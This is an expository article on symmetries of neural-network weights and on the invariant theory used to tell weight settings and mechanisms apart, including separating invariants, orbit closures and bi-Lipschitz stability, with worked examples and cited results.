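# Which functions of a neural network's weights tell different mechanisms apart

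## Weights, functions and the changes that leave a network the same

An artificial neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, and the formula then turns an input, such as an image or text, into an output. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out how a trained network computes its output from its input. One difficulty is that many different settings of the weights give exactly the same output on every input, so anyone who studies one setting is studying one of many descriptions of the same function.

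Invariant theory, a branch of algebra, deals with this kind of redundancy. It studies which quantities stay the same under a given family of changes, and whether those quantities can distinguish any two objects that the changes cannot turn into each other. For networks, this means studying which functions of the weights distinguish settings that cannot be turned into each other by changes that leave the network the same, and whether the differences between such settings are related to differences in mechanism.

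### Two neurons in numbers

A very small network already shows the problem. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, one output, and two hidden neurons in between. A hidden neuron takes a weighted sum of the inputs and passes it through a fixed function, the activation. Here the activation is ReLU (short for rectified linear unit), which keeps a positive number as it is and replaces a negative one by zero. Let the network be

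f(x) = 2·ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂) + 1·ReLU(3x₁ − x₂).

Neuron 1 has incoming weights (1, 2) and outgoing weight 2. Neuron 2 has incoming weights (3, −1) and outgoing weight 1. Software stores these numbers in two matrices. Each row of W₁ holds one neuron's incoming weights, and each column of W₂ holds one neuron's outgoing weights. For the input (1, 1), the weighted sums are 3 and 2, so the output is 2·3 + 1·2 = 8. For (1, −1), the sums are −1 and 4. ReLU turns the −1 into 0, so the output is 4.

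One change swaps the two neurons along with their outgoing weights. Another keeps their order but multiplies the incoming weights of neuron 1 by 10 and divides its outgoing weight by 10.

| Setting | Rows of W₁ | W₂ | f(1, 1) | f(1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 2), (3, −1) | (2, 1) | 8 | 4 |
| Neurons swapped | (3, −1), (1, 2) | (1, 2) | 8 | 4 |
| Neuron 1 rescaled | (10, 20), (3, −1) | (0.2, 1) | 8 | 4 |

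The outputs agree on every other input too. The swap doesn't change them because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. The rescaling doesn't change them because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for every positive c, so the neuron's output is 10 times larger and the smaller outgoing weight cancels the increase. A negative factor would not work. For example, multiplying 3 by −10 gives −30, which ReLU sends to zero, and no outgoing weight can recover the original value from zero.

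### Groups, orbits and invariants

*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, a survey by Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), gives the standard vocabulary for such changes. A group is a collection of changes that includes doing nothing, a change that undoes each member, and the result of making any two of its changes in a row. The reorderings of two neurons form a group with two members. The rescalings form an infinite group, in which each member is a pair of positive factors, one for each neuron.

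A group action is the rule by which each member of a group changes the weights. One group can act in several ways. With ReLU, if a neuron's incoming weights are multiplied by c, its outgoing weight must be divided by c to keep the network's function the same. If the activation also squared its result, the neuron's output would be multiplied by c², so the outgoing weight would have to be divided by c² instead. A symmetry of the weights is a change from a fixed group that leaves the network's function the same.

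The orbit of a setting is the set of all settings reachable from it by changes in the chosen group. If the group includes both reordering and rescaling, the orbit for the network above consists of every setting in which one neuron has incoming weights (a, 2a) and outgoing weight 2/a, and the other has incoming weights (3b, −b) and outgoing weight 1/b, for positive a and b and in either order. Because a and b vary freely, the orbit forms two separate two-dimensional surfaces in the six-dimensional space of weights, one for each order of the neurons.

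An invariant is a function of the weights that is constant on every orbit, so whether a function is an invariant depends on the group. Multiplying each neuron's incoming weights by its outgoing weight gives (2, 4) for neuron 1 and (3, −1) for neuron 2. The rescaling leaves neuron 1's vector unchanged, since 0.2·(10, 20) = (2, 4). The swap exchanges the two vectors, so the unordered pair is an invariant, and so is their sum, (5, 3). The sum of the squares of all six weights stays at 20 under the swap but rises to 511.04 under the rescaling, so it is an invariant of reordering but not of rescaling.

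Invariants can also be too coarse to distinguish networks that compute different functions. A network with incoming weights (4, 1) and (1, 2) and both outgoing weights equal to 1 has the same vector sum as the original, (5, 3), but on the input (1, −1) it gives 3 where the original gives 4. Separation theorems give conditions under which a set of invariants distinguishes all such networks.

The quotient is the space formed by treating each orbit as a single point. Near the example network it has four dimensions, the six of the weights minus the two along the orbit. An invariant is a function on the quotient. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) combines reordering and rescaling into one group and argues that the quotient is the right space for local analysis, because a step along an orbit changes the weights but not what the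 network computes.

### What goes wrong with raw weights

Rescaling can change which neuron has the larger incoming weights without changing the network's behaviour. In the original setting, the incoming weight vector of neuron 2 has a length of about 3.2, and that of neuron 1 about 2.2. In the rescaled setting, neuron 1 has the larger weights because its vector now has length 22.4.

Ranking the neurons by gradient has the same problem as ranking them by weight, because the rescaling reverses the order. The gradient of the output with respect to a weight is the rate at which the output changes as that weight changes. At the input (1, 1), the rescaling lowers this rate from 2 to 0.2 for each incoming weight of neuron 1 and leaves it at 1 for each incoming weight of neuron 2. The two rankings are opposite both before and after the rescaling.

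Pal and Rai (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, conclude that a quantity that changes under a symmetry is a property of the particular weights chosen to represent a function, not of the function itself. Their example is a popular method for estimating how uncertain a trained network's predictions are. For the one-neuron network c·ReLU(ax), the method tunes itself using a² + c², which changes when a doubles and c halves, even though c·a stays the same. The method therefore gives different uncertainties for two networks with identical predictions.

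Rescaling a network's weights can change which parts a pruning method removes, even when the network's outputs stay the same. In a transformer, the usual architecture of language models, an attention head determines how much each position in a text draws on every other. It uses the product of two matrices, the queries and the keys, so multiplying one by c and dividing the other by c changes no output. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, rescaled the heads of a trained text classifier this way, checked that its predictions stayed the same, and used gradient size to choose 22 heads to remove from each version. The two lists differed in four heads. One pruned model kept an accuracy of 94.84%, while the other fell to 50.92%, which is about chance for a task with two possible answers.

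That is the largest of 14 audits, and it used deliberately chosen scales. Released models are much closer to balance. In the eight public models that Kim examined, rescaling by factors between 0.837 and 1.077 was enough to balance the paired matrices. Still, even the mildest rescalings tested changed the rankings, and common compression tools routinely rescale or rotate weights before pruning. By choosing the scales freely, Kim can produce any ranking of the heads. Gradients with respect to the input don't have this problem, because they depend only on the function the network computes.

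*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) attributes to Barbiero and colleagues the strong view that if an explanation changes between two internal descriptions that produce the same behaviour, the change comes from the interpreter's choice of description and not from the model. The paper objects that this view doesn't explain how a broken symmetry leads to a concrete failure of a method. The two pruned classifiers are a fair answer to that objection, at least for gradient scores. The paper also raises the concern that researchers will favour the symmetries that people find easy to interpret, which no pruning experiment addresses.

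### Which layers allow which changes

The symmetries depend on the type of layer. Besides ReLU layers, the important case is the bilinear layer, D((Lx) ⊙ (Rx)), where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each hidden neuron h computes two weighted sums of the input, with weights l_h and r_h (a row of L and a row of R), multiplies them, and sends the product on with outgoing weights d_h (a column of D). Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the bilinear layer as a gated linear unit without the nonlinearity. Gated linear units, the standard hidden layers of modern transformers, apply a nonlinear activation function to one weighted sum and multiply the result by another. Bilinear layers do almost as well as gated linear units in language modelling, and an analyst can work out from their weights alone how each pair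 of inputs interacts.

A bilinear neuron with l = (1, 2), r = (3, −1) and d = 2 computes 2(x₁ + 2x₂)(3x₁ − x₂), which is 12 at the input (1, 1). Multiplying l by 10 and r by 2 and dividing d by 20 gives 0.1·30·4 = 12 again. So each bilinear neuron has two free scale factors, where a ReLU neuron has one, and both may be negative. Rescaling by these factors doesn't change the neuron tensor d ⊗ l ⊗ r, the array of all products of one entry of d, one of l and one of r. Here it is a two-by-two array with rows (6, −2) and (12, −4). The layer tensor is the sum of the neuron tensors over the whole layer, so reordering the neurons doesn't change it either.

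The neuron has one more symmetry. Exchanging l and r leaves the output the same, because the order of two factors does not affect their product, but it changes the neuron tensor, whose rows become (6, 12) and (−2, −4). The tensor's symmetric part, with rows (6, 5) and (5, −4), stays the same, because x₁x₂ equals x₂x₁ and the output depends only on the sum of their coefficients. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Are Two Networks the Same?* that the symmetric part of the layer tensor determines the function of a bilinear layer. All this assumes that both sides receive the same x. A neuron that computes (l·x)(r·y) from two different inputs does not have this symmetry.

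A nonlinearity on one side removes some of this freedom. Breslow (2026), in *Gated MLPs as Symmetry-Broken Rank-1 Bilinear Attention*, shows that the two sides can then no longer be exchanged, and that one can't be scaled against the other unless multiplying the activation's input by a positive factor multiplies its output by the same factor, as with ReLU. The weights on the side without the nonlinearity can still be multiplied by a factor, even a negative one, if the outgoing weights are divided by it. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) makes this point for sign flips.

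Fewer networks stay the same under rotations. In the ReLU example, a quarter turn of the hidden space changes the weighted sums at the input (1, 1) from (3, 2) to (−2, 3), and the matching turn changes the outgoing weights from (2, 1) to (−1, 2). Without the ReLU, the output would still be (−1)(−2) + 2·3 = 8, but the ReLU replaces the −2 with 0, so the output is 6. An activation that works entry by entry singles out the neurons as the axes of the hidden space. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) calls such a basis privileged by construction. The product ⊙ in a bilinear or gated layer has the same effect. Reordering the hidden dimension still preserves the layer's function, but a general rotation does not, as *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) notes for gated layers.

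Kozyra and Bronstein (2026), in *Interfaces and Modules*, list the symmetries of common layers. In short form, with the bilinear case added:

| Part of the network | Changes that keep the function, besides reordering |
|---|---|
| ReLU layer | one positive factor per neuron |
| Layer with a smooth activation such as GELU or SiLU | no rescaling |
| Bilinear layer, same input on both sides | two nonzero factors per neuron; exchange of l and r |
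| Gated layer with a GELU or SiLU gate | one nonzero factor per neuron, between the ungated side and the output |
| Two matrices that matter only through their product (consecutive linear layers, queries and keys) | any invertible map of the space between them |
| Residual stream of a transformer, with a normalisation that has no preferred axes | rotations |

The residual stream is the running vector that every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested its symmetry on a 200-million-parameter model. They multiplied every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream by a random rotation or its inverse, and the loss changed by much less than it varies between training runs with different random seeds. The symmetry means that many settings of the weights are equally good, but it does not determine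 which of them training will find. Ordinary training does not treat all directions alike, and it puts very large values on a few coordinates of the stream, an effect that Elhage and colleagues provisionally attribute to the optimiser.

### Same orbit, same function, same mechanism

Two settings of the weights can be related in three ways that are easy to confuse. They lie in the same orbit if a symmetry from the chosen group turns one into the other. They have the same function if their outputs agree on every input. They have the same mechanism if they compute that function in the same way, leaving open exactly what "the same way" means. Settings in the same orbit have the same function, because a symmetry by definition leaves the function unchanged.

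The converse fails, because the set of all settings that compute a given function, called its fibre, can contain many orbits. Suppose both neurons of a ReLU network have incoming weights (1, 2), with outgoing weights 2 and 1. The network computes 3·ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂), and so does the one with outgoing weights 1.5 and 1.5. No reordering or rescaling connects them, because the earlier invariant gives the vectors (2, 4) and (1, 2) for the first network and (1.5, 3) twice for the second. Kozyra and Bronstein call such coincidences accidental, since they depend on special values of the weights, here the identical incoming weights. A neuron that never switches on also produces them, because its outgoing weight can be anything. These coincidences can change the shape of a fibre considerably. Zhao and colleagues cite a result for tanh networks in which one spare neuron per layer is enough to join all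 the separate reordered copies of a minimal network into a single connected set. The problem of identifiability is how often a function determines its weights up to the listed symmetries.

It is harder to say when two networks have the same mechanism. Consider two bilinear layers with two neurons each, both of which compute x₁² − x₂². The first layer squares x₁ in one neuron and x₂ in the other, then subtracts. The second multiplies x₁ + x₂ by x₁ − x₂ in one neuron, and the other neuron's weights are all zero. On the input (3, 1), the first layer computes 9 − 1 and the second computes 4·2. Reordering, rescaling and exchange cannot turn a neuron whose weights are all zero into one that contributes to the output, so the layers are in different orbits in the same fibre. Anyone who thinks of a mechanism as a sequence of steps will say that these are two mechanisms, because the first layer does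 two multiplications and the second does one. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues would count the layers as equivalent, because they treat two models as equivalent when their functions agree up to a positive factor. They want a measure of similarity to ignore whether a mechanism is in one neuron or spread over many.

A definition of mechanism could also distinguish between networks in the same orbit. In the online notes *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023), the statistician Cosma Shalizi imagines a network in which unit 37 represents a grandmother's face. If rotations of the hidden space are symmetries, the same orbit contains networks in which no single unit represents the face. A definition that mentions unit 37 would separate these networks from the original, and competing definitions disagree about whether to do so. Shalizi concludes that finding the face in one unit was luck, mostly due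 to where the optimiser started.

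## When invariants tell all orbits apart

To apply a definition of mechanism that treats a whole orbit alike, we need a way to decide whether two settings of the weights are in the same orbit. Trying every change in the group is rarely practical. A layer with 20 hidden neurons has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ reorderings, and there are infinitely many rescalings. Invariants give a shorter test, because two settings are in different orbits if any invariant takes different values at them. Whether equal values of all the invariants also imply the same orbit depends on the group and on which functions we allow as invariants.

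### Generating and separating sets

The classical theory starts with polynomials in the weights. Sums, differences and products of invariant polynomials are also invariant, so the invariant polynomials form a ring. A generating set is a list of invariant polynomials that produce all the others through addition, multiplication and scaling by constants.

A separating set has to meet a weaker condition. Kemper (2024), in *Invariant Theory*, defines it as a set of invariant polynomials such that whenever some invariant polynomial takes different values at two points, some member of the set does too. The set therefore doesn't have to distinguish two orbits that no invariant polynomial distinguishes. Dym and Gortler (2023), in *Low Dimensional Invariant Embeddings for Universal Geometric Learning*, call this algebraic separation and contrast it with orbit separation, in which any two different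 orbits get different values. Below, "separating" without a qualifier means orbit separation.

An example from Kemper shows how much smaller a separating set can be. The cyclic group of order n acts on pairs of complex numbers (x₁, x₂) by multiplying both by the same nth root of unity, a number ζ with ζⁿ = 1. This multiplies a term of degree k by ζᵏ, so a polynomial is invariant when n divides the degree of each of its terms. The n + 1 terms of degree n, from x₁ⁿ through x₁ⁿ⁻¹x₂ to x₂ⁿ, generate the ring. None of them is superfluous, because a product of two non-constant invariants already has degree 2n or more. But three of them are enough to separate:

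f₁ = x₁ⁿ, f₂ = x₁ⁿ⁻¹x₂, f₃ = x₂ⁿ.

If x₁ is not zero, the formula x₁ⁿ⁻ᵏx₂ᵏ = f₂ᵏ/f₁ᵏ⁻¹ gives the other generators. If x₁ is zero, every generator except f₃ is zero. For n = 4 and the point (2, 1), f₁, f₂ and f₃ are 16, 8 and 1, and the formula gives the other two generators as 8²/16 = 4 and 8³/16² = 2. For n = 100 there are 101 generators, but these three invariants still separate the orbits.

The difference arises because the formula uses division, which is not allowed when building invariants from a generating set. The missing generators are still related to the separating invariants by polynomial equations. For n = 3, only g = x₁x₂² is missing, and g² = f₂f₃. Kemper proved a general result for a large class of groups. If each separating invariant is homogeneous, meaning that all its terms have the same degree, then every invariant solves an equation of this type, with leading coefficient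 1 and other coefficients that are polynomials in the separating invariants. *Polarization Algebras and the Geometry of Commuting Varieties* (Katz, 2025) gives another proof.

### Finite groups

For a finite group, invariant polynomials separate all orbits. Kemper's proof builds the necessary invariants explicitly. It encodes a point v = (v₁, …, vₙ) as a polynomial v₁ + v₂t + … + vₙtⁿ⁻¹ in a new variable t, so that two points are equal exactly when their polynomials are. With a second new variable y, it then forms one factor for each member g of the group and multiplies them all:

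F_v(t, y) = ∏ ( y − (gv)₁ − (gv)₂t − … − (gv)ₙtⁿ⁻¹ ).

Replacing v with another point of its orbit only reorders the factors, so the coefficients of F_v are invariants. Each coefficient is a polynomial in v of degree at most the size of the group.

Now suppose v and w give the same coefficients, so F_v = F_w. The identity element of the group gives F_w the factor y − w₁ − w₂t − … − wₙtⁿ⁻¹. Factors of this form are irreducible and polynomials factor uniquely, so F_v must have the same factor. Comparing the coefficients of the powers of t gives w = gv for some g in the group, so v and w are in the same orbit.

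The smallest interesting case is the group that either leaves a point (x₁, x₂) of the plane alone or flips both signs. The product has two factors:

(y − x₁ − x₂t)(y + x₁ + x₂t) = y² − x₁² − 2x₁x₂t − x₂²t².

Its coefficients give x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂², the three invariants of the cyclic group with n = 2. They are 9, 3 and 1 at both (3, 1) and (−3, −1), which are in the same orbit. At (3, −1), which is in a different orbit, x₁x₂ is −3.

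The construction is a poor algorithm. The product has 3,628,800 factors for the reorderings of ten neurons, and Kemper warns that expanding it takes an enormous amount of computation even for groups of moderate size.

### Compact groups

The product over the group is not defined for an infinite group such as the rotations, but an average can replace it if the group is compact. A group of matrices is compact if the entries of its members stay within fixed bounds and the group contains all its limits. Rotations form a compact group, but multiplications by nonzero numbers do not, because those numbers can be arbitrarily large.

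Invariant polynomials separate all orbits of a compact group acting linearly on a real space. Any two different orbits are closed, bounded and disjoint, so some continuous function is 0 on one and 1 on the other. The Stone–Weierstrass theorem states that polynomials approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded set, so some polynomial p is within 1/3 of that function on both orbits. Since p may not be invariant, we replace p(x) with the average of p(gx) over all g in the group, using the Haar measure, which weights all members of a compact group evenly. The average is an invariant polynomial that is at most 1/3 on the first orbit and at least 2/3 on the second. *Invariant polynomials and machine learning* (2021) also uses Stone–Weierstrass and averaging over the group to show that invariant polynomials approximate every continuous invariant function on a closed and bounded set.

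Averaging x₁² over all rotations of the plane gives (x₁² + x₂²)/2. This average is 12.5 at both (3, 4) and (5, 0), which are rotations of each other. When rotations and reflections act on several vectors at once, the inner products between the vectors separate the orbits. Inner products are not enough if the group contains only rotations. The pair (1, 0), (0, 1) and the pair (1, 0), (0, −1) have the same inner products, but no rotation turns one pair into the other. Dym and Gortler add determinants, which are 1 for the first pair and −1 for the second.

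### Rescaling and closed orbits

Both proofs break down for the simplest rescaling. Let a nonzero number t act on two weights by

(w, a) → (tw, a/t).

A neuron with no activation multiplies its input by w and then by a, so replacing (w, a) with (tw, a/t) for any nonzero t leaves its output unchanged. This replacement multiplies the term wⁱaʲ by tⁱ⁻ʲ, so every invariant polynomial contains only terms with i = j and is therefore a polynomial in the product wa.

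For a nonzero number c, the points with wa = c form one orbit, a hyperbola. The points with wa = 0 form three orbits: the origin, the points (w, 0) with w ≠ 0, and the points (0, a) with a ≠ 0. Every continuous invariant, including every invariant polynomial, takes the same value on all three. The orbit of (1, 0) contains the points (0.1, 0), (0.01, 0), ..., which approach the origin, so a continuous invariant must have the same value at (1, 0) as at (0, 0). The same argument applies to (0, 1). For a neuron, these are the cases where w, a or both are zero.

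The closure of an orbit consists of the orbit and all its limit points, and an orbit is closed if it equals its closure. Here the hyperbolas and the origin are closed. The other two orbits are not closed. They are disjoint, but their closures meet at the origin.

For a reductive group, every invariant polynomial takes the same value at two points exactly when the closures of the points' orbits intersect. Over the complex numbers, a group is reductive if it has a Reynolds operator, a linear rule that turns each polynomial into an invariant one and leaves invariant polynomials unchanged, as averaging does for a compact group. This large class includes finite groups, groups of rescalings and the group of all invertible matrices of a given size.

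If the closures of two orbits intersect, every invariant polynomial takes the same value on both, because polynomials are continuous. Conversely, if the closures are disjoint, Hilbert's Nullstellensatz gives two polynomials p and q with p + q = 1, where p is 0 on the first closure and q is 0 on the second. It follows that p is 1 on the second closure. Applying the Reynolds operator to p gives an invariant polynomial that is still 0 on the first closure and 1 on the second.

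The closure of each orbit contains exactly one closed orbit, as Domokos recalls in *Typical separating invariants*. The quotient built from polynomials, whose coordinates are the generating invariants, therefore has one point for each closed orbit. For the two weights, this quotient is a line with coordinate c = wa, and the point c = 0 represents three orbits. If t instead multiplies both coordinates, (x, y) → (tx, ty), every orbit's closure contains the origin, so the only invariant polynomials are constants and the quotient is a single point.

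Without a Reynolds operator, invariant polynomials can fail to distinguish even closed orbits. The shears (x, y) → (x, y + sx), for any number s, do not move points with x = 0, so (0, 1) and (0, 2) are each a closed orbit. But a polynomial invariant under the shears cannot depend on y, so it has the same value at both points.

### What changes over the real numbers

The theorem about closures needs complex numbers, but networks have real weights. Suppose t must be positive, as for a ReLU neuron. Then (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are in different orbits, one on each branch of the hyperbola wa = 1. Both orbits are closed, but the invariant polynomials are still the polynomials in wa, so none of them separates the two points. The sign of w is also invariant, and it separates them.

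Invariants can also fail to separate orbits when t can be any nonzero real number. If t acts by (w, a) → (t²w, a/t²), the same two points are still in different orbits, but the complex factor t = i would connect them. These examples show that Dym and Gortler's remark that separation for a complex group implies separation for the real groups inside it is too broad. Their results don't depend on the remark, because they prove each case directly. Compact groups don't have this problem, because the averaging proof works directly with real numbers.

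Separating orbits can also take fewer invariants over the real numbers. For the sign flip of the plane, x₁² − x₂² and 2x₁x₂ are enough if the coordinates are real. The squares of these two values add up to (x₁² + x₂²)², and x₁² + x₂² cannot be negative, so the two values determine it. They therefore also determine x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂². Over the complex numbers the two invariants are not enough, because (1, 0) and (0, i) both give the values 1 and 0 but are not related by a sign flip. Kemper gives a similar example with a group of order three.

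### How many invariants are enough

For any group acting in dimension n, some set of at most 2n + 1 invariant polynomials separates every pair of points that invariant polynomials can separate. Kemper describes this as folklore that is hard to credit to anyone. The proof starts with a longer list of invariants and projects to a shorter one. A theorem of Hilbert's gives a finite list f₁, …, f_k that separates all these pairs. For any two points v and w, write the differences fᵢ(v) − fᵢ(w) as a vector with k entries. Choosing v takes n parameters, choosing w takes another n, and multiplying the vector by a number takes one more. The set of all multiples of all such vectors therefore has dimension at most 2n + 1.

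If k is larger than 2n + 1, some direction in the k-dimensional space is not the direction of any difference between two vectors of invariant values. Projecting along that direction leaves k − 1 combinations of the original invariants. The projection sends only multiples of the chosen direction to zero, so no nonzero difference becomes zero. Repeating this step reduces the number of combinations to 2n + 1. These combinations usually mix terms of different degrees, which makes them less convenient to work with.

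*Separating Invariants of Finite Groups* (Reimers, 2017) states this bound with n as the number of algebraically independent invariants, which can be smaller than the number of weights. For the rescaling of two weights, this lowers the bound from five to three, though the product wa alone is enough.

For finite groups there are also lower bounds on the number of separating invariants. If a finite group acts on an n-dimensional complex space, n separating invariants can be enough only if the group is generated by reflections. A reflection is a transformation whose fixed points form a subspace of dimension n − 1. Emilie Dufresne proved this for linear actions, and Reimers extended it to many nonlinear ones. Suppose the group swaps two points p and q in the plane, so that n = 4. The swap fixes only the points with p = q, which form a subspace of dimension 2, so it is not a reflection and four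 invariants cannot be enough. The general bound gives nine invariants, but five are enough, namely the two coordinates of p + q and the products δ₁², δ₁δ₂ and δ₂², where δ = p − q.

Projection requires computing the long list of invariants before shortening it. Dym and Gortler avoid this by drawing invariants at random from a family p(x, u), where each value of the parameters u gives one invariant of x. For any two different orbits, the values of u at which their invariants agree must form a set of lower dimension than the whole parameter space. The family must also meet a technical condition, which polynomials, rational functions and continuous piecewise linear functions satisfy. If the points of interest form a set of dimension D, almost every choice of 2D + 1 values of u gives invariants that separate all orbits in that set.

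The proof again counts dimensions. Suppose we draw m parameters. A failure consists of two points in different orbits and m parameters that all fail to tell them apart. The two points contribute at most 2D dimensions, and each parameter has at least one degree of freedom fewer than an unrestricted one. The set of failures therefore has at most 2D − m more dimensions than the space of all parameter choices. With m = 2D + 1, it has at least one dimension fewer than that space, so the bad choices have measure zero.

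For the sign flip, the functions (u₁x₁ + u₂x₂)² are a suitable family, and the theorem's bound is five of them. An older result that Dym and Gortler cite shows that three are enough, so the bound isn't always the best possible. It is most clearly useful for large problems. For 1,024 points in three-dimensional space, up to reordering, the usual generating set has about 180 million polynomials, while 2D + 1 is 6,145. The bound is lower still if the data fill fewer dimensions than the space around them. In a small experiment, Dym and Gortler took two lines in a high-dimensional space of such point clouds and reordered the points at random. Three invariants were enough for an ordinary neural network to classify accurately which line a cloud came from, which matches the theorem's bound for D = 1.

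### Separating almost everything

Dym and Gortler also show that D + 1 random invariants are enough for generic separation, which allows failures on a set of lower dimension. For example, the cyclic group's invariants f₁ and f₂ separate all orbits with x₁ ≠ 0. The third invariant, f₃, is needed only where x₁ = 0, since f₁ and f₂ are both zero at (0, 1) and at (0, 2). Similarly, the product wa separates all orbits of the rescaling except those on the axes.

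Separating only generic orbits can require far less computation, not just slightly fewer invariants. For graphs with weighted edges, up to relabelling of the nodes, no known polynomial-time algorithm separates all orbits, but separating generic graphs is easy.

Dym and Gortler point out that a set of invariants can separate orbits generically on a large space and fail everywhere on a smaller set inside it. The neural networks of interest may all lie in such a set, because their weights are not random draws. Pruning sets weights to exactly zero, and a designer may force two weights to be equal. A theorem about generic weights gives no guarantee for either kind of network.

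### Alternatives to polynomials

Rational functions, which are quotients of polynomials, can separate orbits even when the only invariant polynomials are constants. When t multiplies both x and y, the ratio x/y is invariant and distinguishes lines through the origin. But it is undefined where y = 0, and no choice of value at the origin makes it continuous there. For multiplication by arbitrary invertible matrices, Dym and Gortler use quotients of determinants, which separate the orbits of full-rank matrices and are undefined for all other matrices. In other cases, rational functions separate no more orbits than polynomials do. For (w, a) → (tw, a/t), Kemper computes that every rational invariant is a rational function of wa, so rational invariants cannot separate the three orbits with wa = 0.

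Functions that test whether a weight is zero can separate those three orbits. *Polynomial Bounds for Invariant Functions Separating Orbits* (Kadish, 2010) adds to the usual arithmetic a "quasi-inverse" {f}, which equals 1/f where f is nonzero and 0 where f is zero. The product f·{f} is therefore 1 where f is nonzero and 0 where f is zero. For the two weights, the functions wa, w·{w} and a·{a} separate every orbit. On those three orbits, they take the values (0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

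Kadish proves that finitely many functions of this kind separate all orbits of any algebraic group over the complex numbers, meaning a group defined by polynomial equations. For a fixed group, the number of functions and the total length of their formulas grow only polynomially with the number of variables and the degree of the action. However, these functions can be discontinuous. For example, w·{w} is 1 when the weight w is 10⁻¹² and 0 when w is zero, so anyone who applies the method to rounded numbers has to choose a threshold below which a weight counts as zero.

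A normal form replaces each point with one representative of its orbit, so it separates all orbits. For the two weights, the representative can be (1, wa) if w ≠ 0, (0, 1) if only w is zero, and (0, 0) if both are. This normal form also has jumps, since the nearby points (0.001, 1) and (0, 1) have representatives (1, 0.001) and (0, 1). Whether jumps occur depends on the group and on the rule for choosing representatives. Sorting a list of numbers is a continuous normal form for reordering. Sorting points in the plane by their first coordinate, with the second to break ties, also separates the orbits but is not continuous. For example, (0, 5) comes before (0.001, 1), but moving the second point slightly to (−0.001, 1) reverses the order. Jumps do not matter when the entries are exact, as in catalogues of matrix multiplication algorithms with integer coefficients.

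### Stability under small errors

Continuity alone isn't enough in practice either. Computers round numbers, and two training runs never end at exactly the same weights. Separation guarantees that different orbits have different values, but it sets no lower limit on the difference, so two orbits that are far apart can have values that agree to ten decimal places.

To measure this, one needs a distance between orbits. If the group preserves lengths, as reorderings, rotations and sign flips do, the natural choice is the smallest distance between a point of one orbit and a point of the other. Call it d(x, y). Cahill, Iverson and Mixon (2023), in *Towards a bilipschitz invariant theory*, study invariant maps f for which there are positive constants α and β with

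α · d(x, y) ≤ ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ β · d(x, y)

for all x and y. Such a map is bi-Lipschitz. The constant β limits how much a small error in the weights can change the invariants, and α ensures that distant orbits have clearly different invariants. With the best possible constants, the ratio β/α is the distortion of the map, and a distortion of 1 means that the map preserves all distances up to scale. The ratio has a direct use. If a program searches for the nearest neighbour of a network by comparing invariants, the orbit that it finds is at most β/α times as far away as the true nearest one.

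Polynomials usually fail this test. For the sign flip, let f(x) be the two-by-two matrix of products xᵢxⱼ. The point (0.001, 0) is at distance 0.001 from the origin, but the matrices differ by only 0.000001. At (1000, 0), the distance is 1,000 and the difference is 1,000,000. So no positive α or finite β works for all points.

Wilkinson's polynomial, (z − 1)(z − 2)⋯(z − 20), is a more extreme case. Its coefficients are invariants of the unordered list of its roots, 1, 2, …, 20, and the coefficients of such polynomials separate all unordered lists of 20 numbers. But Cahill and colleagues recall that changing the coefficient of z¹⁹ by no more than a rounding error noticeably moves several of the roots.

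For the sign flip, dividing the matrix by the length of x fixes the problem. The matrix at (0.001, 0) then differs from the matrix at the origin by 0.001, which is the distance between the orbits. For two vectors of length 1 whose inner product has absolute value s, the squared distance between the orbits is 2 − 2s, and the squared difference between the matrices is 2 − 2s². The difference between the matrices is therefore √(1 + s) times the distance between the orbits, a factor between 1 and √2. Cahill and colleagues show that these bounds hold for vectors of all lengths, and that no map into a Euclidean space has a distortion below √2.

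The repaired map cannot be differentiable at the origin. If f(x) = f(−x) and f has a derivative at the origin, that derivative must be zero. Near the origin, f then changes more slowly than any positive multiple of the distance, so α cannot be positive. Cahill and colleagues prove that for a finite group, no bi-Lipschitz invariant is differentiable at a point that a non-identity member of the group leaves in place. Unless the group is trivial, the origin is such a point, so polynomials alone cannot be bi-Lipschitz on the whole space.

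Separating polynomials can still be adequate in places. *Invariant Shape Analysis of Surfaces with Spherical Topology* (2026) shows that for compact groups, they are bi-Lipschitz near points with no unusual symmetry, provided that their derivatives there satisfy a rank condition. Near certain symmetric shapes, the guarantee is much weaker. Orbits whose invariants differ by ε can be a distance of order ε^(1/3) apart, so an error of one millionth in the invariants could hide a distance of about one hundredth between orbits.

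Functions made of linear pieces avoid this flattening. One example is the max filter, which compares x with a fixed vector z by taking the largest inner product between z and any point in the orbit of x. For the sign flip, this is the absolute value of the inner product of z and x. *Distortion of Random Max Filters over Reflection Groups* (2026) gives a theorem for finite groups that preserve lengths. An invariant map that separates orbits is bi-Lipschitz if it is continuous and piecewise linear, and if multiplying x by a positive number multiplies the map's value by the same number. The theorem covers max filters, sorting-based invariants, and invariant ReLU networks without biases. Blum-Smith, Derksen and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating the Euclidean distortion of an orbit space* that, in dimension n, almost any 2n max filters separate all orbits of a finite group.

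A finite distortion can still be too large to be useful. The best bound that Blum-Smith and colleagues cite for all finite groups grows a little faster than the group's size to the power 5/2. For the sign flip, it allows a distortion of 132, but the best possible value is about 1.41. For reorderings of ten numbers, it allows about 2 × 10¹⁸, although sorting preserves the distances exactly. Studying one group at a time gives better results. For the cyclic group of order n acting on pairs of complex numbers, Blum-Smith and colleagues find a smallest possible distortion of n·sin(π/2n), which is 1.5 for n = 3 and stays below 1.58 for every n.

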